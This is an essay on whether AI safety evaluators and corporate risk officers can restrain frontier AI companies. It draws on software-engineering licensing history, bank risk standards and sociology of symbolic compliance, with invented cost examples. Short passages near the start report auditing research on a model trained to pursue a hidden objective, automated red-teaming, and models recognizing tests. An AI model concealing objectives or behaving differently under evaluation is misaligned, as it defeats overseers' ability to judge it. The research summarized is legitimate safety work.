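The community at the center of AI safety has never had a formal way to keep other occupations out. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) traces its ideas to the study of human extinction, to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, and to longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant future. The paper examines the community's web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. Through these networks people learned whose work to trust, so reputation largely took the place of a degree or license. Members spread into technology companies, universities and policy organizations. The paper also criticizes the community for settling on a narrow set of technical solutions and ignoring outside work. Personal trust probably helped a small group grow quickly,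 but it gives a lawyer or safety engineer outside the network no reason to defer to the group's judgment.

### Dependence on a few employers

Much of this growth took place outside universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* points out that less than a decade ago a handful of graphics processors was enough to train a language model, so a university lab could in theory have made the breakthrough that led to GPT. The breakthrough came from OpenAI in 2018. The most capable models now cost far more to train than a university can afford, and a few companies decide who may examine them closely.

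An experiment at Anthropic showed how much this access can matter. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to identify it. The three teams that could study the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. With four teams the result is only suggestive, but it fits the company-function view well. A doctor who leaves a hospital can treat patients elsewhere, but an evaluator who leaves a frontier company loses access to the model and the computing power, and probably the right to describe what the tests found.

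Evaluators have some bargaining power. Kroll and colleagues note that companies compete fiercely for AI developers, and that leading experts leave employers they think are not serious about safety. However, this power belongs to individuals and depends on the job market. A company that loses a respected evaluator can hire someone more agreeable, and no professional body can object.

### Automated evaluation

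AI systems now do part of the evaluators' work. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a free tool in which one AI model poses as users and tries to provoke bad behavior from the model under test, while another scores the transcripts. Anthropic first used it to test 14 models in 111 scenarios. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Bricken, Wang and colleagues gave an AI agent the same kind of puzzle that the four human teams had faced. The agent found the hidden objective in 13% of its attempts, and in 42% when a second agent combined the findings of many attempts. Models have improved greatly since, so these figures probably understate what such agents can do in late 2026.

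Automation speeds up the routine part of the job. From 4 successes in 200 attempts, Larkfield can infer only that the true rate is between about 0.5% and 5%. An automated tester could make 20,000 attempts overnight, and if 400 succeeded, the company would know that the rate was close to 2%. The company would still have to make the harder judgments, such as whether 2% was tolerable and whether the model had recognized the test.

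By 2026 sociologists were asking what skill remains in AI safety work. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a paper for a sociology conference that August, examines how researchers make speculative dangers tangible, for example by building small-scale versions of them or stress-testing a model. Designing such an experiment and checking whether an AI evaluator shares the faults of the model it evaluates are both much harder than running a standard test. A profession could perhaps base its claim to scarce skill on this work.

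But far fewer people may be needed for it, and the company will own the tools that contain much of their know-how. Automation may also remove the routine testing through which beginners learn judgment under supervision. AI systems may before long be able to design experiments too.

### The license that software engineers did not want

On March 18, 1937, a gas explosion at a school in New London, Texas, killed nearly 300 students and teachers. The legislature responded that year by creating a state board and requiring a license to practice engineering. In 1965 it exempted employees of private companies, mainly because industry considered the requirement too restrictive, according to the Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors.

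In June 1998 the Texas board became the first state board to recognize software engineering as a branch of engineering it would license. Donald Bagert received the first Professional Engineer (PE) license in the field, and more than 60 others received theirs based on their experience (Wittliff, 2012, *Finally, a PE Path for Software Engineers*). The board also wanted an exam and asked for help from the field's two main associations, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the IEEE Computer Society. They seemed natural partners because they had been working together since 1993 to establish software engineering as a profession, with projects on a body of knowledge, a curriculum and a code of ethics.

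In May 1999 the ACM's council declared licensing premature, and in June 2000 it withdrew from the joint committee, which it thought had become too closely tied to the Texas plan. Communications of the ACM, the association's magazine, gave two main reasons. Candidates would have to study subjects such as fluid mechanics and thermodynamics, which have little to do with software. More importantly, the public would take a license as a promise that its holder could produce dependable software, and the council thought nobody knew enough to make that promise. *Not Now, Not Like This*, a column in the same magazine, made the same point by noting that there were no building codes for programs.

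The ACM also set up a task force on safety-critical software under John Knight and Nancy Leveson. Leveson is a pioneer of system safety, and both Dobbe and Kroll et al. rely on her work. In *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* (2002), Knight and Leveson reported that the task force had unanimously rejected licensing as impractical and ineffective. They found no agreed body of knowledge for safety-critical software. The licensing exams were multiple-choice and took about three years to update, which was too slow for computing. Licensing law would exempt almost everyone who wrote such software, because they worked for companies or the government. A voluntary certificate would need the support of most practitioners and employers, and both had largely ignored earlier certificates.

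Events in Texas bore them out. Ken Kennedy and Moshe Vardi, computer scientists at Rice University, wrote in *A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing* (2002) that after four years the license had had "practically no effect" and that none of their students had asked about it. In 2006 Texas stopped granting licenses on experience alone, so software engineers had to pass an exam in another branch of engineering to get one.

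Supporters of licensing software engineers kept trying. NCEES, the national council that runs the engineering exams, agreed to develop one for software after ten state boards wrote in favor. A survey by the IEEE Computer Society had found that two-thirds of software engineers supported the idea. Laplante, in *Safe and secure software systems*, predicted that at least ten states would require some software engineers to hold a license by 2013, and that the rest would probably follow within a few years.

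NCEES held the first software engineering PE exam in April 2013, and 81 candidates took it over five annual sittings. *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018), from the National Society of Professional Engineers, reports that the April 2017 exam had 15 first-time candidates, compared with 317 for chemical engineering and 37 for agricultural and biological engineering. In February 2018 the NCEES board decided to end the exam after the April 2019 sitting. One obstacle was that candidates first had to pass a general engineering exam, for which many good software engineers had the wrong background. Tim Miller, the council's director of exams, also said in the article that it was hard to attract candidates when state boards did not regulate the work.

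Two-thirds of survey respondents supported an exam, but taking it required time and money and brought most of them no benefit, because their employers did not ask for a license and the law exempted them from needing one. Wittliff, then president of the engineers' society, wrote that companies had resisted licensing and that the exam's sponsors never aimed to change the exemption. In 2001 about 40% of civil engineers held licenses, compared with 10% of electrical engineers. Knight and Leveson attributed such differences to how many engineers serve the public directly or sign documents that a state requires.

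Frontier evaluators are in much the same position as the software engineers. Nearly all are employees, their knowledge changes faster than an exam board could follow, and no state requires their signature. Software engineers became numerous, well paid and hard to replace without becoming a profession. But they did not gain a standing right to refuse work they considered unsafe, and that right may matter more for AI safety.

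### What a law or an accident could change

Defenders of the professional view can argue from medicine and accounting that agreed knowledge might come after a license, not before it. Some of the ACM's advisers hoped that licensing would help software engineering mature, and another writer in Communications of the ACM claimed that it had "a good track record" of helping other fields mature. The Texas license does not settle this argument, because so few people had to hold it. A fair test would need a law that made the license compulsory.

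An accident could produce such a law quickly. Texas engineers gained legal control of their work within months of the New London explosion, which work on curricula would not have done. They lost much of that control 28 years later, when memories of the explosion had faded and employers objected. An AI accident might therefore create a profession, but the profession would have to keep defending its position against its members' employers.

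The law would not have to cover everyone in the field. Knight and Leveson noted that on a construction project only the engineer who authorizes the designs needs a license, however many people worked on them. Frontier companies release few major models a year, so a rule requiring a licensed evaluator to sign for each one might need only a few dozen licensed people. This would avoid most of the practical objections to licensing a whole workforce.

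The ACM's deeper objection, that a license promises more than anyone can deliver, would still apply, although a narrower promise might answer it. Company auditors give an opinion on the accounts after carrying out recognized checks, but they do not guarantee that there has been no fraud. An evaluator's signature could have a similarly limited meaning.

Without a law of this kind, employers will probably keep defining the work, since nothing in the software engineers' experience suggests that employers would give up control voluntarily. Even with such a law, responsibility for signing might go to another occupation, as NHS England's safety role for health software went to senior clinicians.

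## The view that a well-designed risk office can restrain a company

A company can give its AI risk executive real authority without waiting for a profession to form or a legislature to act, because its board can adopt rules that make her objections hard to ignore. People who hold this view think that most AI risk executives are weak because their companies have organized the job badly, and that banks have already worked out most of what a better arrangement needs.

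### The cost of an override

Suppose a company gains G by releasing a model on time instead of after the delay its risk officer wants. It loses C by overriding her, which includes board scrutiny, any required disclosure, the damage if she resigns and the legal exposure if the model does harm. A chief executive who compares only G and C will override her when G is larger and otherwise accept the delay.

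The dispute at Larkfield is an example, again with invented numbers. The risk executive wants to delay the release by six weeks to stop the model from writing attack code. Releasing it on March 1 instead is worth $40 million. At first she can only advise. The chief executive sees a 5% chance that someone will use the model to attack a hospital in those six weeks. If that happened, there would be a one in five chance of the risk executive's memo coming out in court and adding $300 million to the damages, so the expected cost of the memo is $3 million. There is also a 10% chance that she will resign in public and cost the company $50 million in lost staff and customers, which adds $5 million. C is therefore $8 million, less than the $40 million from releasing on March 1, so the company releases the model that day.

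Larkfield then adopts a rule that the chief executive must give a board committee written reasons before overriding her. A court would now be certain to see the memo, which raises the expected legal cost to $15 million. Defending the decision to the directors adds another $12 million. That brings C to $32 million, which is still too low. If Larkfield also promises to tell its largest customers about any override, overriding her would cost it an expected $15 million in lost contracts. C is then $47 million, and the objection holds.

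| Expected cost of an override (invented, $ million) | Advice only | Written reasons to the board | Notice to customers as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal exposure | 3 | 15 | 15 |
| Resignation | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Board scrutiny | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Lost contracts | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| C | 8 | 32 | 47 |

The margin is thin. If a competitor announced a launch for the same week and G rose to $90 million, the chief executive would override her despite both rules. A design that works in ordinary disputes may fail when the most money is at stake. Small penalties do little to help. California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation when a company breaks its own frontier safety framework, according to Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. A fine of that size would hardly have affected Larkfield's decision.

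The model assumes that the chief executive weighs the company's gains and losses equally. Someone whose bonus depends on the launch may care more about G than about a lawsuit that could arrive after they have left. The model also assumes that the officer finds the problem and dares to object. When C is clearly larger than G, the chief executive will usually agree to a delay before the dispute reaches the board. An outsider who sees no overrides therefore cannot tell whether the risk office is strong or too timid to object.

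### What gives an objection weight

If the officer has no direct access to the board, the chief executive decides what the directors hear and can override her with almost no scrutiny. Regular private meetings with the board's risk committee make this access easier to use, because an officer who has to request a special meeting reveals a dispute. If she meets the committee every quarter without other executives present, she can raise a concern much earlier. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, recommended in 2015 that chief risk officers be able to meet directors in this way.

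These rights are of little use to an officer who is afraid to exercise them. If Larkfield paid its risk executive a $300,000 bonus for a launch in March, she would lose money by reporting a serious fault in February. Pay that does not depend on launches removes that penalty. Requiring the board's consent to dismiss her makes it harder for the chief executive to avoid an objection by replacing her. Neither measure protects her from slower ways of sidelining her, such as leaving her out of meetings.

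She also needs her own staff. If the testers answer to her and have their own computing budget, she can check an engineer's claim without the engineer's help. A right to information lets her see test results and launch plans as early as the product managers do. Early access matters because G tends to grow as a launch approaches. A six-week delay may cost Larkfield little in December but more by late February, when the company has bought advertising and promised the model to customers.

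If a company fixes its release criteria in advance, any later dispute is about whether to waive them. Suppose Larkfield had announced in November that it would not release a model if attacks of this kind succeeded more than 1% of the time. To release a model that exceeded this limit, the chief executive would have to waive a published rule, which is harder to explain to a board or a court than a disagreement with one employee. Executives may also accept a strict limit more readily in November, when nobody knows which launch it will delay.

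Such criteria need precise wording. Larkfield's 200 attempts are too few to show whether the true rate is above 1%, so the company would have to specify how many attempts the testers make and what happens when the result is uncertain. Published criteria are usually much vaguer. Stelling and colleagues examined twelve companies' frontier safety frameworks, and all scored below 25% for defining how much risk the company would accept. The frameworks' thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no way to measure them.

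### The standards for large American banks

In 2014 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, put most of these features into guidelines known as its heightened standards. They cover banks with average assets of at least $50 billion. Each bank's chief risk executive must have unrestricted access to the board. The board or its risk committee must approve that executive's appointment, removal and pay, and no head of a business unit may supervise the risk staff. The bank must also state in writing how much risk it will accept, with numerical limits, and have a procedure for telling the board about breaches.

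One provision that would be especially useful at an AI company requires the risk staff to tell the board or its risk committee about significant cases in which their assessment of a risk differs from the chief executive's. Under such a rule, Larkfield's directors would learn of the dispute even if nobody asked them to settle it. The standards do not give the risk executive a veto. If a bank does not meet them, the OCC can demand an improvement plan and order the bank to carry it out.

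Most of the banks under these standards may soon be exempt from them. In December 2025 the OCC (2025) proposed raising the threshold from $50 billion to $700 billion. That would reduce the number of covered banks from 38 to 8, according to KPMG's *OCC Heightened Standards* (2026). Mondaq's *OCC Proposes Higher Threshold for Applying Heightened Standards* counts organizations instead of banks and reports a reduction from 31 to 5. The comment period ended on March 2, 2026, and the OCC does not appear to have issued a final rule since.

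In August 2026 the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation told their examiners to concentrate more narrowly on material financial risks (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). Examiners may now pay less attention to matters such as who appoints the risk officer.

KPMG describes the proposal as part of an effort to fit rules to a bank's size, complexity and risk. It is not a finding that the standards failed. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *OCC Proposes to Raise Threshold for Applying Guidelines Establishing Heightened Standards* (2026), the proposal would free most large institutions to use whatever risk framework suits them best. An AI company could still copy the standards almost word for word, but no examiner would check whether it followed them, and its board could repeal them before an important launch.

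### Schuett's proposals for AI companies

*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), by Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes how AI companies could adopt the three lines model. A single senior executive would be answerable for the risks that research leads and product managers take. A chief risk officer, with risk, legal and compliance staff, would provide oversight and report to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. Schuett thought companies should probably not give this oversight role to their existing safety, ethics and policy teams, because those teams rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management. Many of today's AI risk executives lead such teams.

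The third part of the scheme is internal audit, which *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) develops further. The head of internal audit tells the board how far to trust the chief risk officer's report to it on how large the risks are. At Larkfield, an auditor could check how the testers chose their 200 prompts and whether anyone had left out awkward results. The auditor could also attend the meetings where managers decide whether the model meets the company's framework, and take complaints from whistleblowers.

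Schuett cited the OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023, after directors reportedly came to believe he had withheld information from them. Internal auditors would have given the directors another source of information, though Schuett conceded that nobody knows whether this would have changed the outcome. Auditors also slow a company down, senior managers can find informal ways to influence them, and few people understand both auditing and AI.

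Evidence that the three lines model works is scarce. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors, 75% said their organizations followed it, but Schuett found no good study of whether it reduces risk. One criticism is that the overseers may not realize they see only what the risk-takers choose to show them. Schuett argued that the result depends mostly on how a company implements the model. This is plausible, but it makes the model hard to test, because a defender can always attribute a failure to poor implementation.

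AI companies have been slow to adopt these proposals. When Schuett looked, none of the frontier developers seemed to have a chief risk officer, a board risk committee or an internal audit function. In the assessment Stelling and colleagues published in December 2025, the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%. Anthropic scored 75%, while Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 scored 25% each. Seven of the twelve scored 0% on internal audit. These scores measure what companies promised in their frameworks, so actual practice may be better or worse.

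The same assessment gives the design view some support. A company that adopted the best commitment made by any of the twelve on each point would score 75% on risk governance, compared with a median of 20%. That gap was wider than the gaps for identifying, analyzing or treating risks. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, whereas researchers are still developing methods for analyzing the risks of frontier AI. If so, a company could improve its reporting rules long before it knew how to measure every risk.

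European rules now encourage this. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that companies can follow to comply with the AI Act, commits signatories to justify their criteria for acceptable risk and describe who is responsible for managing it. They must also record how and why they change their frameworks, which makes it harder to relax a limit quietly before a launch. The Commission gained the power to enforce the underlying law on August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) gives companies a template, including a section on responsibilities, resources and risk culture.

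The code also requires signatories to make someone responsible for assuring the board that the company's risk processes are adequate. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) proposed ways for internal auditors to do this. Auditing a model directly gives the best evidence about its dangers, but the results go out of date as people find new ways past its safeguards, and the audit can delay a release. Auditing the rules for approving releases and overriding objections is cheaper, and the findings last longer. Major models come out about every 110 days, so an auditor who visited once a year would miss most of the decisions. Gomez and colleagues favor an in-house head of audit who brings in outside specialists and controls how much sensitive information each of them sees.

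### Influence that officers earn

Risk officers with the same formal powers can differ greatly in how much their companies listen to them. For *Risk Management at Crunch Time*, Mikes studied the chief risk officers of fifteen large international banks from June 2006 to June 2007, just before the credit crisis, using surveys and more than fifty interviews. Regulators expected all these banks to manage their risks formally, but only eight of the officers were closely involved in strategic decisions. Mikes concluded that an officer's influence over the business depended on "the quality and credibility of their insights" as well as on authority from regulators.

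Mikes called four of the eight strategic advisors. They distrusted complicated models and relied on long experience of how banks get into trouble. They often visited the business units to look for dangers that nobody could yet measure, and they challenged the assumptions behind business plans. The other four were strategic controllers, who built models that measured risk across the whole bank and had the business units judged partly by the results. A unit that earned a high profit by taking large risks would then look less successful. Models alone were not enough to give a risk officer influence. An officer at another bank had the necessary methods but little say in strategy.

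About two-thirds of the influential officers reported directly to the chief executive. Mikes thought this partly reflected the support that top management had given them, though defenders of good design might credit the reporting line for their influence. Chief executives may have an officer report to them because they already value the officer's advice. In that case, a company that copied only the reporting line might not give its risk officer the same influence.

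Mikes (2011), in *From Counting Risk to Making Risk Count*, describes a risk team that lost a dispute at a bank given the pseudonym Fraser. The team calculated how much capital each business unit needed to cover its risks, and a larger allocation made a unit's profits look less impressive. It proposed a new method after concluding that some units were taking more risk than the old one showed. The fastest-growing unit, which also made the largest profit, rejected its new allocation as too high. For two years the unit's experts attacked the method as unlike anyone else's and accused the team's head of pursuing a vendetta. He and his team eventually left the bank.

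The new head of the team had worked in the unit that won. The project now had a steering group that included the most powerful units, and it settled on a more conventional method that raised allocations across the bank without radically changing any one unit's. Everyone approved the method in November 2002. The risk staff had gained a lasting role in how the bank measured performance, but they probably had to accept a lower allocation for the fastest-growing unit than they wanted. Risk staff may have to give up part of an objection to gain this kind of influence.

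Formal position was a poor guide to influence at two of the other banks. Bank B's chief risk officer reported to the chief executive and helped set the agenda of its capital and risk committee, but stayed out of strategy. After the bank lost heavily in the financial crisis, a senior member of the risk staff told Mikes that suggesting different decisions to the board was "not my job". At Goethebank, another pseudonym, the chief risk officer reported to the finance chief and had only about 30 staff, yet regularly discussed strategy with the board. Even so, Goethebank's analysts noticed in 2002 that its insurance division's share portfolio was getting riskier, but the bank did not act until losses appeared in the accounts.

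*How experts gain influence* (Mikes, Hall and Millo, 2013) explains how risk staff gain influence by comparing two British banks, Saxon and Anglo, whose risk groups officially had the same influence. Saxon's group did important work throughout the bank, while Anglo's got little notice outside its own specialty. Saxon's risk managers looked for important problems beyond their usual territory and made tools that other managers used, such as a quarterly risk report. They included those managers' ideas but kept control of the design, and they made sure everyone could understand the results. Anglo's risk managers did only some of these things well.

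This suggests that a memo in late February is a poor way for an AI risk executive to begin. Larkfield's risk executive could instead produce a short report on every model, starting early in its development, that shows how often attacks succeed, how that compares with earlier models and what a fix would cost. If product managers helped to choose the measures, they would find it harder to dismiss the results later. Such a report would mainly reduce G. A chief executive who had watched the attack rate rise since December might plan a later launch, or doubt that releasing on March 1 was worth $40 million.

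Both routes that Mikes found may be harder to follow at an AI company than at a bank. Strategic advisors drew on decades of losses and crises, but few people have worked on frontier models for even one decade. Strategic controllers needed measures that the rest of the bank would accept, and AI companies have not yet defined acceptable risk very precisely. An influential risk officer may also lack the power to stop something. Mikes did not try to connect the officers' roles with how their banks fared in the crisis, and an officer can become a valued adviser partly by choosing objections that the business can accept.

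Rules help most when a risk officer has little influence, for instance because she is new or because a launch is so valuable that nobody wants to listen to her. They can also stay in force after she leaves, when much of her influence is lost. An AI company that wants a strong risk office therefore has reason to adopt the rules even if it completely trusts its current officer.

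## The view that risk offices mainly lend legitimacy

Suppose Larkfield gives its risk executive private meetings with directors, a bonus that does not depend on launches and her own staff of testers, but still releases every model on the date the product team chose. Defenders of good design would call this poor implementation, but skeptics expect it because they think companies create such offices largely to reassure customers, regulators and judges, who can see that an office exists but rarely see what it does.

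### Structures that companies adopt for outsiders

Meyer and Rowan made the classic version of this argument in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). They argued that organizations add departments and procedures not only to coordinate complicated work, as sociologists had usually assumed, but also because society regards them as proper. A company without an expected department looks backward or negligent, even if the department would do no good, and has a harder time attracting support and money.

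When the structure gets in the way of the work, the organization could abolish it, but would lose the support that came with it. Admitting that the structure is for show would discredit the organization, and promising reform would concede that the current arrangement is failing. Meyer and Rowan thought that organizations more often turn to decoupling, in which managers keep the structure but set vague goals, inspect little and collect little data on results. Hospitals, for example, try to ignore information on how many patients they cure.

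Decoupling can happen without anyone being cynical. Meyer and Rowan described a "logic of confidence" in which people assume their colleagues are doing their jobs properly, and tactfully avoid checking. Many also work hard behind the scenes to make things function. A risk executive's sincerity and diligence are therefore not evidence that her office matters.

According to this theory, decoupling is most likely where outsiders cannot easily judge an organization's output. Larkfield's customers can tell within days whether a new model writes good code, but not whether its safeguards fail in 1% or 3% of attacks. The frontier safety frameworks fit the theory only in part. Their loose limits on acceptable risk look like the vague goals that Meyer and Rowan described, though they may be loose because nobody yet knows how to measure these risks well. The theory also predicts that organizations in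 one industry will adopt similar structures, but most of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined did not provide for an executive risk officer.

Meyer and Rowan counted professions among the things organizations adopt for appearances. An employer that delegates work to a recognized profession has an accepted reason not to inspect that work closely. A respected credential for AI risk staff might therefore make outsiders more confident in a company without giving the staff any more say over its releases.

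### How judges came to accept the office as proof

Meyer and Rowan argued mainly from examples such as schools and hospitals. Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, tested similar ideas on American employers. In a 1992 article, summarized in Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*, she studied how employers responded to the vague civil rights law that also created work for Dobbin's personnel officers. She surveyed 346 organizations and traced when they had created equal opportunity offices and rules against discrimination. She called these "symbolic structures" because they show attention to the law whether or not they change whom an employer hires.

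Such a symbol is most valuable to an employer if a court accepts it. Edelman, Linda Krieger and colleagues studied how often courts did so in a random sample of 1,024 federal opinions in employment discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999. Law students with at least 100 hours of training recorded how the judges treated 45 types of policies, offices and procedures. The students counted a case as deference if the judge took one of these structures as evidence of fair treatment without even a minimal analysis of whether it was adequate.

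In *Leopold v. Baccarat* (2000), an employee said her supervisor had harassed her. Her employer's policy told her to complain first to her immediate supervisor, the man she was accusing, and did not promise to protect her from retaliation. The court acknowledged these features of the policy but ruled for the employer, observing that "any reasonable policy will do".

Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, reported that judges deferred to employers' structures more often over time. Deference appeared in 20 to 30% of district court opinions in the 1970s and 1980s and in more than 35% by 1999. In the appeals courts, it rose from zero before 1980 to almost 30% by the mid-1990s. For each structure that a judge deferred to, the odds that the employee won anything were about two-thirds lower, after allowing for the type of case and the judge's politics.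 An employee who otherwise had an even chance would have had about a one in four chance. Employers did almost as well when a judge deferred to a structure without examining it as when a judge examined it and found it adequate.

Written opinions cannot show that deference decided these cases, since a judge who had already chosen to rule for the employer might cite its policies as justification. Krieger and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole pattern. The link between deference and rulings for employers was strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favor employees. It also held in a group of 450 rulings where the law forbade judges to draw inferences in the employer's favor. Either way, employers who read these opinions learn that an ineffective policy may still protect them.

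This changes the calculation of what an override would cost Larkfield. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a hospital attack would cost a company with no risk office $600 million, and that a judge impressed by the office would cut this to $300 million before considering any memo. If the chance of an attack is 5%, the office saves Larkfield an expected $15 million, while the risk executive's memo still costs it only $3 million. Before counting the cost of running the office, Larkfield is $12 million better off with an office it ignores than with no office.

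That advantage disappears if the chief executive must give the board written reasons for an override, because the memo's expected cost then rises to $15 million. A company that wanted a risk office mainly for its legal value would therefore be willing to appoint a risk executive but reluctant to keep a record of her objections. This reluctance is one way for outsiders to tell the two kinds of company apart.

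Nobody knows whether courts will be as lenient with AI companies. Judges took decades to become so accepting of personnel procedures, and a jury might care little about Larkfield's risk office after the company's model had helped shut down a hospital. But California's SB-53 already penalizes a company for breaking its own safety framework. Edelman's work suggests that officials may come to check whether a company followed its framework without considering whether the framework was any good.

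### How an office could make a company less careful

If Larkfield's risk office were merely decoupled, Larkfield's releases would be as dangerous as before. They could become more dangerous if other managers took the office as permission to worry less. Psychologists call a related tendency moral licensing, in which people who have done something good feel freer to behave badly. In an experiment by Benoît Monin and Dale Miller, participants who had first had the chance to reject sexist statements were more willing to say that a job suited a man better than a woman.

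*The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin 2017) applies this idea to banks as part of its explanation for why they used more risky derivatives after appointing chief risk officers. The managers of a trading desk need not have done anything good themselves, because their employer earned the moral credit by making the appointment. In a University of Toronto article, Pernell explained that a new risk officer can also signal that risk is being handled elsewhere, an effect that does not depend on moral credit. For example, Larkfield's engineers might once have spent December attacking their own model because nobody else would. After the company hires a risk team, they might reasonably leave the job to that team, which tries 200 prompts in February, and the company would then do less testing with more safety staff.

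The laboratory evidence supports only a limited form of moral licensing. *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect* (2025) combined 115 experiments with 21,770 participants. After correction for publication bias, the effect was about half a standard deviation when others could observe the participants and practically zero when nobody could. This suggests that people use their good deeds mainly to protect their reputations. If the same is true in companies, a product manager working alone would not become more reckless because Larkfield had a risk office, but might well mention the office when defending an early launch to the board. These experiments concern individuals and their own good deeds, so they are only indirect evidence about companies.

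Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, was more concerned about the risk officers themselves. In *The Risk Management of Everything* (2004), he argued that as society holds experts more accountable, they become preoccupied with risks to their own reputations. They write more disclaimers, document everything and avoid plain opinions that might turn out to be wrong. Companies likewise start to treat reputational damage as a risk to manage in its own right.

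At Larkfield, an officer who thought this way might write a memo listing forty possible harms without estimating how likely each one was. If one of them happened, she could prove she had warned of it, but the chief executive could not tell from the memo which harm was worth a six-week delay. The officer might also spend more time on offensive jokes, which would embarrass Larkfield within a day of the launch, than on attack code that might never be traced to Larkfield's model.

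Power's argument is awkward for defenders of a well-designed risk office. They rely on written records to discourage overrides, but those records also give the officer a reason to write defensively. A release limit fixed in advance may help, since an officer who has to report whether attacks succeeded more than 1% of the time has less room to be vague. However, Power was interpreting broad trends in auditing and regulation, and did not measure how often risk officers write defensively.

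Kroll and colleagues draw on Power's work when they warn that companies can come to perform risk management as an end in itself. They describe much of the auditing and documentation of AI models as ritual with no proven safety benefit. They also cite Boeing, which argued to regulators that a new subsystem on its 737 MAX had already performed well in a military tanker. The airliner's version differed in important ways that pilots did not know about, and fatal crashes followed. Even so, Kroll and colleagues recommend senior posts for safety staff and rewards for "curmudgeons" who habitually find fault, so they evidently think such posts can be more than symbolic.

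### What staff in technology companies reported

For *Owning Ethics* (2019), Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd interviewed "ethics owners", employees responsible for ethics across a company. These employees had to answer outside critics while working within their industry's usual assumptions. Their colleagues tended to believe that clever engineers could work out ethics for themselves, that most problems had a technical fix, and that ethics should not cost the company much in the market. The ethics owners often responded with checklists and training, which fitted easily into existing routines.

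Sanna Ali and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), based on 25 interviews. They found that companies' AI ethics policies were decoupled from what the companies did. Product teams cared most about launches, so ethics staff struggled to get attention, and the staff could seldom express their concerns in the metrics that managers used. Frequent reorganizations also broke up the relationships they relied on. Staff who raised a problem therefore took a personal risk, which was greater for people from marginalized groups.

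Privacy offices were older and had stronger legal backing, but Ari Waldman found much the same in them. His *Industry Unbound* (2021) draws on interviews with scores of technology workers and on internal documents. Privacy staff produced assessments, policies and training records, while engineers designed products that collected as much data as before. Many of the staff believed they were protecting users. Waldman applied Edelman's theory, arguing that companies had turned privacy law into paperwork and that regulators too often accepted the paperwork as compliance.

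When companies laid off staff in 2022 and 2023, some of them closed their teams for AI ethics and for trust and safety or made them much smaller, as Yoo and colleagues note. The cuts fit the legitimacy view if managers thought outsiders had stopped paying attention. They also suggest that the teams had few defenders inside the companies, which would be surprising if product managers had come to depend on them.

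The work has changed in at least two ways since those interviews. Frontier evaluators can often express a concern as a number, such as 4 successful attacks in 200, while the staff Ali interviewed were often trying to describe unfairness to managers who wanted a metric. Frontier safety frameworks also connect such tests to release decisions, with some legal force in California and the European Union. Launch pressure and frequent reorganizations persist, as OpenAI's changes in July 2026 showed. Outsiders know much less about the daily work of frontier evaluators than the interviews revealed about ethics and privacy staff, because most of the public evidence comes from company documents, news reports and people who resigned.

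### Offices that changed results

The best evidence against the view that risk offices are purely symbolic comes from the same field that Edelman studied. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly examined 708 private workplaces. They combined employers' reports to the government from 1971 to 2002 with a survey of when each workplace had adopted its diversity programs, to see whether the share of women and black people in management rose after a program began.

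Training managers to recognize their biases and grading them on diversity both did little. Making particular people responsible for results worked better. After a workplace set up a diversity committee, the odds that a manager was a white woman rose by about 19%, while the odds rose 27% for black women and 12% for black men. Appointing full-time diversity staff and writing affirmative action plans also helped. Training and mentoring produced better results in workplaces where someone was responsible for progress. Krieger and colleagues accept these findings and single out plans with numerical goals and timetables, for which a federal agency could hold employers accountable.

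Employers chose whether to adopt these programs, so the ones that appointed diversity staff may have been more committed to begin with, which might explain some of the improvement. But if such offices were only for show, the type of program should not have mattered so much, because an employer could cite a training course to a judge as easily as it could cite a committee.

Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan found similarly influential people in privacy. For *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011), they interviewed chief privacy officers whom other specialists had identified as leaders in the field. These officers took part in decisions about new products and asked what customers would expect a company to do with their data, not only whether customers had received a legal notice. *Privacy on the Ground* (2015) extended the research to five countries and found that officers in the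 United States and Germany had more influence than those in France and Spain, where the work was closer to filing forms.

The American officers attributed part of their influence to the vagueness of the law. The Federal Trade Commission can act against "unfair or deceptive" practices, and nobody could be sure what it would object to next, so executives needed someone who could judge what was coming. Edelman had found that vague law encouraged symbolic offices. It probably had a different effect here because the commission kept bringing cases, and because new state laws required companies to tell customers when their data had been stolen, however good their written policies were. Executives had seen how much bad publicity other companies suffered.

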